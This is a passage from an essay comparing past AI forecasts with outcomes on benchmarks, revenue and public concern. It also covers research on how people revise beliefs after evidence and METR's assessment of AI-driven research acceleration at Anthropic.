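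Some evidence from late 2026 suggests that progress was faster than the author expected. According to Redwood Research, making engineers ten times as productive might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and colleagues estimated the same 1.7-fold speed-up from AI at Anthropic. If both figures are right, and the gain came through engineering, Anthropic's engineers were far beyond 1.75 times their normal productivity and may have passed the September milestone too. This comparison is rough because AI can also speed up research in other ways, such as by suggesting experiments, and the estimate for Anthropic has a wide range.

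Even clear success on these milestones would mostly show what AI can do inside one company. The author made one forecast that also depends on customers, which was that AI companies would be earning revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year by the start of May 2027.

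## Have past forecasts been wrong about capability, adoption or both?

Nobody can check Redwood Research's revenue forecast until May 2027, but several older sets of AI forecasts have reached their resolution dates. Most of their questions are about what AI will be able to do, and a few are about how much money it will earn, how much work it will assist or how many people will worry about it. If forecasters who underestimated capability had also tended to underestimate adoption, an early milestone would be a reason to expect early adoption.

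### The persuasion tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

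| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups expected less progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who had earned that title by forecasting other subjects, were further off. The four surprises were not independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them.

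The Olympiad forecast also looks worse than it should because forecasters were asked to predict when AI would win the medal, and that question could be settled by 2025 only if the medal came early.

The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. The tonnage depends on how many plants companies build and run, so it reflects diffusion more than capability. But two questions about heavy equipment are weak evidence that people underestimate laboratory progress and overestimate deployment when the technology is software that anyone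 can open in a browser.

The tournament offers little evidence on AI adoption so far, because its questions on labour force participation in rich countries and on software's share of American GDP don't resolve until 2030. The early results also don't show whose forecasts to trust on those later questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. It also found that individual participants did no better overall than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

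### Close on benchmarks, far off on revenue

In a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, 421 people forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The respondents, recruited mainly through the social network X and the site's newsletter, were an unusual group. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI reports the results below. The last column covers people who also gave a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer.

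| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
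| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Respondents predicted most of the benchmarks well, but the FrontierMath median makes their forecasts look more accurate than they were. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on the test before the end of 2024, already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after o3 gave forecasts that were somewhat too high. These errors offset each other, so the pooled median almost exactly matched the result.

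When forecasting Cybench scores, some respondents were partly predicting what companies would publish. They thought a laboratory would hesitate to report a high score on hacking tasks because the score would attract scrutiny.

Across the five benchmark tests, an average of 81% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the result, which suggests that they judged their uncertainty about benchmarks well. For revenue, only 58% did. But all the respondents were forecasting the same revenue outcome, so one unusual year could put it outside many of their ranges even if those ranges are normally about right.

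### Why the revenue forecasts were so low

If respondents misread the revenue question, their answers are no guide to how well people foresee adoption. The question asked for annualised revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Someone who took it to mean revenue over the whole of 2025 would have given a much lower number. In fact, this mistake could account for the entire miss. If annualised revenue had grown at a steady rate from $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $30.4 billion a year later, the companies would have taken in about

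(30.4 − 6.4) ÷ ln(30.4 ÷ 6.4) ≈ $15.4 billion

over the year, almost exactly what the median respondent forecast.

Epoch AI doubts that many respondents mistakenly forecast full-year revenue instead of annualised revenue. The survey gave an annualised starting value, so anyone who multiplied it by a growth rate would have produced an annualised forecast. Of the 33 respondents who explained their reasoning, nine clearly had annualised revenue in mind and two clearly had full-year revenue in mind. The other 22 were vague, which leaves some doubt.

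The starting value was also out of date. It used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and by December the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion rather than $4.7 billion. The effect on forecasts depends on whether respondents noticed. A forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth from $4.7 billion. A respondent who took $4.7 billion for the December figure and expected that growth in a year would have forecast about $22 billion from the correct figure. A respondent who noticed the August date was expecting the same growth over sixteen months, or about 2.5-fold a year, and would still have forecast $16 billion from the correct figure (2.5 × $6.4 billion).

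Even the more generous version explains only part of the underestimate. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple each year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

They may also have gone wrong by applying one growth rate to companies that were growing at very different speeds. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from about $5.5 billion to about $20 billion, less than a fourfold increase. Anthropic started at $0.9 billion, and the AI Futures Project notes that its revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years. Tripling OpenAI's revenue and multiplying Anthropic's by ten gives $25.5 billion, much closer to the result. This is easier to see in hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2025 would have had to bet that Anthropic could grow tenfold yet again.

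The missed revenue forecast probably does reflect faster adoption than people expected, if adoption is measured by spending. Spending on AI grew much faster than forecast, but revenue rises when more people subscribe, when existing customers use more, and when companies charge more. A few thousand firms with large coding bills can add as much revenue as millions of casual subscribers, so the result doesn't show how many people were using AI or for how much of their work.

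### A public that did not share the worry

By contrast, respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem to rise by about 1.6 percentage points, but it rose by about 0.2. Some of those who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and fears about safety to increase concern. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a small round number without much thought.

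The measure is also strict, because a person can worry a good deal about AI and still name the cost of living instead. The result therefore doesn't show that the public is indifferent.

The survey's remaining questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that the rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, and it did. These ratings measure what a model could help someone do, so they belong with capability, although Epoch AI discusses them alongside real-world effects. The survey's only questions about adoption or society were therefore those on revenue and public concern.

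### Grading a deliberately fast scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, graded the ones for 2025 by comparing the pace of real events with the scenario's. A pace of 100% means that events are on schedule, while at 50%, something the scenario placed six months ahead takes a year.

Their overall figure in February 2026 was about 65%, so a development due after twelve months would have taken more than eighteen. By July, with more data, they thought 75% was more accurate. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of this increase may come from dropping old predictions from the August grading, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Progress on one of those benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, had been slower than the scenario predicted, with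 the best system scoring 74.5% instead of 85%.

Revenue was an exception. In the scenario, the leading company's revenue reached $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. In the August grading, the AI Futures Project named public attention to AI as its biggest error. Like the AI Digest's respondents, it had expected a survey measure to rise, but the measure hardly moved. It now wonders whether it chose the wrong survey.

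The scenario also covered a product very like the general-purpose assistant. It predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as "personal assistants" that could order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, and that these agents would "struggle to get widespread usage." Lifland and Kokotajlo judge this correct. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July with an animation of it booking a trip, and few people took it up. The prediction looked only a few months ahead and its own authors graded it, but it treated the product's arrival and its adoption separately and seems to have got both right.

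The scenario predicted that specialised coding agents would do better, and they did. By September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. ChatGPT agent and Claude Code were on sale in the same summer and relied on similar technology, so a forecaster who knew only how capable the models were could not have told which would catch on.

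Progress has since made up some of its lag behind the scenario. Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic in November 2026, five months before the scenario had predicted one that large. The same measure had earlier been well behind the scenario.

### Almost everyone was too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares eighteen months of AI progress with earlier forecasts. He finds that superforecasters and the general public expected the least progress, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever those leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well.

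Todd's forecasts of AI capability were bolder than most but still too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

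Todd offers two reasons for the slow forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, but many people weren't sure this would last, so they forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When a score keeps doubling, going from 2% to 4% takes about as long as going from 10% to 20%, so AI can still score very low on a test a few doublings before mastering it.

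Forecasts made with plenty of recent data have also been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

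Even forecasters with good records made this error. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third of the 421 participants in the AI Digest survey, forecast in January 2026 that the time horizon at 50% success would rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, which Cotra wrote less than two months later, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

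Todd's comparison also includes adoption. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Generative AI was already assisting with about 4.1% of American work hours in November 2024, so they seem to have expected almost no growth. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. This was easier to predict, because big economies rarely change much in eighteen months.

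Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects to judging forecasts by benchmarks at all. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, horizons projected from benchmark results were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The *AI 2027* figures were more than 110 times as long in both cases. Todd and Naam can both be right. Forecasters underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, but anyone who takes a 10-hour benchmark result to mean that AI can do 10 hours of messy office work will expect too much. Naam's comparison may be the better guide to adoption because customers pay for the messy work.

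### Too fast and too slow at once

Events moved at 65% to 90% of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, yet Todd finds that nearly everyone's forecasts were too slow. These findings are consistent because they cover different forecasts. *AI 2027* was among the fastest forecasts anyone had published in detail, while most of Todd's comparisons are with panels whose medians were far slower. For example, if a capability arrives 15 months after forecasts are made, events have moved at 80% of the pace of a scenario that predicted 12 months, but at twice the pace of an expert panel that predicted 30.

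The scenario was also faster than some of its authors expected. It describes the course of events they thought most likely, which is the mode of a distribution rather than the median. When a technology could be delayed in many ways but arrive much sooner in only a few, the mode falls earlier than the median. *AI 2027* has AI automating all coding in 2027, while Lifland's median for a similar milestone was 2030. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace therefore doesn't prove that Lifland's actual forecast was too fast.

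Both sets of forecasts were too low on revenue. *AI 2027* predicted faster capability progress than has occurred, yet Todd points out that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Do capability errors predict adoption errors?

An older tournament offers one of the few direct comparisons. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were not systematically too high or too low. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but this error was small enough that it could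 be due to chance.

Prieto thinks this fits a world where AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects lag behind, but sees problems with that reading. Most of the questions came due before ChatGPT's release or very soon after. The economic questions used measures such as the stock-market value of technology companies, which can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

Set beside the later records, the tournament gives this picture:

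| Forecasts | Capability | Adoption and society |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament, to June 2023 | Too low on benchmarks | Economic indicators slightly too high |
| Persuasion tournament, to mid-2025 | Too low | Main questions due in 2030 |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Mostly close; too low on Cybench | Revenue far too low; public concern too high |
| *AI 2027*, to August 2026 | Mostly too fast | Revenue too low; public attention too high |
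| Forecasts in Todd's comparison, to October 2026 | Too low | Revenue and assisted work too low; jobs and growth about right |

The last row is the only one in which forecasters clearly missed in the same direction on capability and adoption. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey were nearly right about most benchmarks but far too low on revenue. *AI 2027* predicted faster capability gains and slower revenue growth than actually occurred. A forecaster who learned that AI had beaten expectations on a benchmark could not have inferred from this record whether adoption had too.

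The record is also smaller than it looks in the table. Three of the rows include revenue, and in each it is mostly the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026. If fewer programmers had been willing to pay those two companies, the results in all three rows would be different. Apart from revenue, the only scored forecast of use is the share of work that AI assists. No row has a scored forecast of wages or of how much AI has changed what any institution does.

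The sizes of the errors are hard to compare as well. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so a forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low, whereas revenue has no ceiling and can easily be double the forecast. People choosing questions also favour benchmarks on which current systems score poorly, because a test that AI has already mastered makes an uninteresting question. Those low starting scores leave much more room for upward surprises than for downward ones.

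Forecast accuracy also depends on who is forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that in Steinhardt's contest, the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were better calibrated than the superforecasters on another platform, who underestimated progress by the widest margins. It is much safer to say that superforecasters underestimated AI than to say the same of AI Digest readers, most of whom work in AI and already expected rapid progress.

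A better test would follow individuals to see whether those who underestimated benchmark scores also underestimated use. The AI Digest survey could provide a start, since up to 317 people answered both its revenue and benchmark questions, but one year's revenue is only one outcome. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Todd joined in 2025, asks about both benchmarks and use every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median of the panel's 339 experts expects AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030 and to provide daily companionship for 15% of adults.

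## Do people revise too much or too little after a surprise?

Forecasters who start too low can still do well if they revise by the right amount when evidence arrives. Hardly anyone calculates that amount using likelihood ratios. Economists and psychologists have measured what people do instead, and several groups of AI forecasters have published their revisions, so we can ask whether each revision was too large or too small.

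### Knowing the direction but not the distance

Someone who reads that an AI system has broken a record usually knows which way the news points, but has only a vague idea of how much it should count. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, build a model on this difference. They measure the strength of evidence by the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, ignoring the sign. In the model, a person guesses the strength, knows the guess is rough, and so shades it towards the strength of an ordinary piece of news. Weak evidence then seems stronger than it is, and strong evidence seems weaker. In the version they fit to data, the average is

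perceived strength = k × (true strength)^β,

where β lies between 0 and 1 and is closer to 1 for people who are better at telling strong evidence from weak.

To test the model, they showed 500 people a card from one of two large decks. One deck had more spades and the other more diamonds, in proportions that changed from round to round, and participants gave the probability that the card came from each deck. Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. The best fit was k = 0.88 and β = 0.76. Applied to the forecaster who starts with a 20% belief in fast AI progress, that fit gives:

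| True likelihood ratio | Ratio the average participant would act on | Correct posterior | Posterior reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.09 | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| 1.2 | 1.27 | 23% | 24% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 31% | 31% |
| 6 | 3.9 | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 83% | 65% |

On average, participants switch from revising too much to revising too little at a ratio of about 1.8, which is the ratio for a suit that makes up 64% of one deck and 36% of the other. The assistant's early arrival has a ratio of 6, well above that, so the average participant would have raised their estimate only to 50% instead of 60%.

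Overreacting to weak evidence looks harmless in the table, but weak evidence comes along much more often. Suppose twenty separate news stories each favour fast progress by a ratio of 1.05. Together they should take the forecaster from 20% to 40%. Someone who misjudged each story as the card players did would end up at about 60%, as if a general-purpose assistant had arrived. (This is probably an upper limit, since participants who saw several cards together reacted less than they did to one card of the same total strength.)

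Earlier experiments had mostly found that people react too little to evidence. But in the comparable ones, the more common suit or colour made up at least 60% of the deck or bag, so participants rarely saw weak evidence.

### From card decks to markets

People might behave differently with a subject they know than in a card experiment, which resembles a maths exam. Augenblick and colleagues therefore asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a hypothetical game went on. A basket that takes the lead changes that chance only slightly in the first quarter but a lot in the fourth. The fans allowed for this, but not enough. They overreacted to early baskets and underreacted to late ones, with the switch coming in the third quarter.

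The other two settings were a sports prediction market, with over 5 million transactions on about 260,000 events, and about twenty years of prices for S&P 500 stock index options. Nobody knows the correct probability at each moment in these markets, so the test compares two quantities that should match on average for anyone who updates correctly. The first is movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. The second is the fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p × (1 − p).

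The original assistant example passes this test. The forecaster had a 10% chance of going from 20% to 60% and a 90% chance of slipping to about 15.6%. Expected movement is

0.1 × 0.4² + 0.9 × 0.044² ≈ 0.018,

and uncertainty falls from 0.16 to an average of about 0.142, which is also a drop of 0.018. A forecaster whose probabilities swing back and forth for years without getting any closer to 0 or 1 would have far more movement than that.

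When an option was several months from expiring, daily news was weak evidence of where share prices would end up, but traders overreacted to it and option prices moved too much. In the last two weeks before expiry, when news was strong evidence, the overreaction disappeared or became an underreaction. The sports market showed broadly the same pattern.

A new AI model is strong evidence about next year's benchmark scores and usually weak evidence about the labour market of 2035. If AI forecasters resemble these traders, they will revise their benchmark forecasts too little and their labour market forecasts too much. The run of benchmark forecasts that were too low, even with recent data, fits the first prediction. The second is untested because nobody can score forecasts for 2035 yet.

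### What is going on, and what comes next

How much forecasters revise depends on the question they are asked as well as the strength of the evidence. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) told participants about an imaginary firm that was either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, with a lot of random variation. After seeing one month's growth, participants estimated the probability that the firm was good and forecast the next month's growth.

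Judging whether the firm is good and forecasting its growth are almost the same question. Someone who thinks the firm is 70% likely to be good should forecast growth of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. Yet 61% of answers moved too little and 24% too much when people judged the firm, while 40% moved too little and 54% too much when they forecast its growth.

The gap came largely from shortcuts. When judging the firm, people left their starting belief unchanged in 30% of answers. When forecasting, they gave exactly 100 or 0 in a fifth of answers, as though the evidence had settled which kind of firm it was. In another 12%, they repeated the growth figure they had seen. Reminding them of their own probabilities while they forecast hardly helped, although most could do the multiplication as a separate problem.

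A person who sees an AI milestone faces both kinds of question, one about the state of the world (whether progress is fast) and one that calls for a forecast (when the next system will arrive). In the earlier example, the next system arrives in 2030 if progress is fast and 2040 if it is slow, so a forecaster who gives fast progress a 50% chance should expect 2035 on average. The experiment suggests that many people would say they were undecided about the pace of progress but still plan for 2030.

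Societal impact also depends on the lag between capability and impact. A forecaster who jumps from "the assistant is here" to a picture of society in 2035 skips two sets of probabilities and will probably revise too much. The forecaster can avoid this by writing down the probability of fast progress, then the dates under each hypothesis, then the lags, and multiplying. In the experiment, just seeing the first number made little difference, which is some reason to insist on doing the multiplication.

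### Do good forecasters take small steps?

*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied how people revised their forecasts in a four-year tournament with almost 500 questions about world politics and more than 400,000 predictions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less accurate forecasters tended either to repeat their first answer or to make rare, large revisions.

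The tournament's results don't rule out moving 40 points after one event. The forecasters who took small steps did better mainly because their first estimates were better, which left less to correct. The tournament also used questions on which most news is minor, such as whether a leader would still be in office in six months.

The forecaster in the assistant example should make both small and large revisions. Their probability of fast progress should fall by a few percentage points a year while no assistant exists, then jump to 58% at once if one arrives in 2025. A forecaster who refused to move more than five points a month would take eight months to reach 58%, and their forecast would be predictably too low until then.

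Making frequent updates is a better habit to copy than making small ones. Someone who checks every month for the steps that lead up to a milestone will have revised their forecast partway before it arrives, so the final revision will be smaller. A large revision can be the right response to the news and still be a sign that the forecaster missed earlier, weaker evidence.

### Thirteen years earlier in one year

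AI researchers made a very large revision to their forecasts after ChatGPT. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and compared the answers with a similar survey from 2022. In 2022, researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. In 2023, they gave the same chance by 2047. Their date for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, moved from 2164 to 2116. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks had moved by only a year.

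The forecast wait for machines that can do every task fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 to 93. Each wait shrank by a little over a third, even though the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for the first and 48 years earlier for the second.

A rough calculation suggests that a thirteen-year shift requires only fairly strong evidence. Suppose researchers considered a fast world where the milestone comes in 2035 and a slow one where it comes in 2070. If they gave the fast world a 30% probability, their average forecast would be about 2060. To move that average to 2047, they would have to raise the probability to about 66%. That takes a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, which is lower than the assistant's. The release of both ChatGPT and GPT-4 within a year could plausibly have been evidence that strong.

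The revision may even have been too small. AI researchers surveyed a year later still predicted that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics decades later than it did. But that is only one, narrower question, and nobody can check the 2047 forecast yet.

The survey's wording affected the answers more than the year's news did. In 2023, researchers' forecasts for when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation were 69 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The respondents also differed between the surveys, which may explain some of the change in forecasts.

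Respondents were told in both questions to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt, so the revision was about capability. Even "full automation of labour" in this survey means that machines could do every job, so 2116 is not a forecast of when human work will disappear.

### A panel that barely moved on impact

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked about societal impact directly, and asked twice. In summer 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are a level 7 technology ("of the decade"), electricity is level 8 ("of the century") and agriculture is level 9 ("of the millennium"). The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times:

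| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people answered twice, so changes in the sample cannot explain the result, as they might for the researcher surveys. The superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. The superforecasters had underestimated AI capability by more in past tournaments, so they had more reason to revise.

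Whether a rise of 0.2 levels is too little for nine months of rapid progress depends on how much an expert expects the pace of progress to affect AI's importance. Suppose an expert expects level 7.5 if AI progresses slowly and 8.5 if it progresses quickly. Then a rise of 0.2 levels corresponds to a rise of 20 percentage points in the probability of fast progress. Going from 40% to 60%, for example, requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If the expert expects a smaller gap between the two scenarios, the same 0.2 levels requires a larger change in that probability. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey saw only a weak link between capability and growth, and an expert who shares that view could reasonably learn a lot about AI's capabilities and barely change their forecast of its impact.

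Participants' revisions also differed more than the average suggests. About 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered theirs by more than one level over the same nine months. Some of this may be carelessness, since people rarely remember exactly what they answered nine months earlier. Participants may also disagree about whether the news should raise or lower their forecasts. Someone might conclude from better models and modest economic effects that AI matters less than it seemed. Augenblick and colleagues assume in their model that the direction is clear, and when it isn't, they expect people's revisions to shrink towards zero. This may describe how experts revise forecasts of impact better than how they revise forecasts of capability.

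### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes revisions to its forecasts more often than almost anyone, and they have gone in both directions. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. By November 2025 it was around 2030, after progress had been slower than the scenario projected. In December the group released a new forecasting model with later dates, mainly because it estimated that partly automated research would speed up AI progress less.

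During 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues announced that every forecaster in the group now thought this would probably happen in 2027, assuming no large deliberate slowdown. They named METR's report on Anthropic, published five days earlier, as the biggest reason.

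Someone who updates correctly will reverse direction fairly often, so moving later and then earlier does not by itself show bad judgement. A single reversal is also too little evidence for the movement test. METR's evidence suggested that partly automated research was already speeding up progress a good deal. This is more telling than the reversal because it contradicted the particular assumption that had helped push the dates back.

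### What METR saw and what the public can see

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed people there about fifteen times and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. The public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

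The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its progress seem to accelerate more than it did, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

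The division matters for the figure that surprised forecasters, an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. That figure combines a doubling of the pace, which has some public support, with METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted. Outsiders are therefore updating partly on data and partly on their trust in METR, which took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work.

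### How far the report should have moved anyone

If a person's whole opinion had been the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, with its chance of under 4% for a speed-up of 1.7 or more, METR's report should not have convinced them. Suppose METR would produce such a report 60% of the time if the speed-up really were that large, and 10% of the time if it were smaller, since the measurement is noisy. Then a 4% prior becomes

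(0.04 × 0.6) ÷ (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%.

A forecaster would need a prior of about 14% to reach even odds after the same report. Those who accepted the figure immediately must have trusted METR much more than this calculation assumes, or their own model much less. Trusting the model less is quite reasonable, because a forecaster can find a model useful and still think there is a fair chance that it is badly wrong. The AI Futures Project took the result as a sign that the model was wrong and listed possible faults.

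It also produced new estimates. Adjusting the model to match a 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, while simpler extrapolations ranged from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own staff. If those sources are too optimistic, most of the dates are too early.

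Cotra gives a separate reason for a large revision. AI capability depends on better algorithms and more computing power, and AI is mainly speeding up the work on algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth, they must now improve three times as fast for total growth to double, because (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2. If they used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery takes 3² = 9 times as much research labour. Cotra uses a range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to roughly 10, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and so need more labour each month to keep up the pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

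So a modest-sounding doubling may imply that AI is already doing a large share of the research, but only if the doubling is real. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI again accounts for 80% of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up is only about 1.3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so a speed-up of 1.3 would hardly have surprised him.

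Mowshowitz made only a small update and thinks that anyone who needed a large one had misjudged the earlier evidence. Six weeks earlier, the document Anthropic released with its Opus 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) had also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which are a new kind of product, not a sign that AI was doing the research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

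Anthropic's public statements could also have been more informative. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. An outsider reading the public statement could reasonably have guessed 1.3. Mowshowitz is probably right that many forecasters gave too little weight to the signs they had, as we would expect from the card experiment when evidence is strong. But some of the surprise arose because only insiders had the relevant information.

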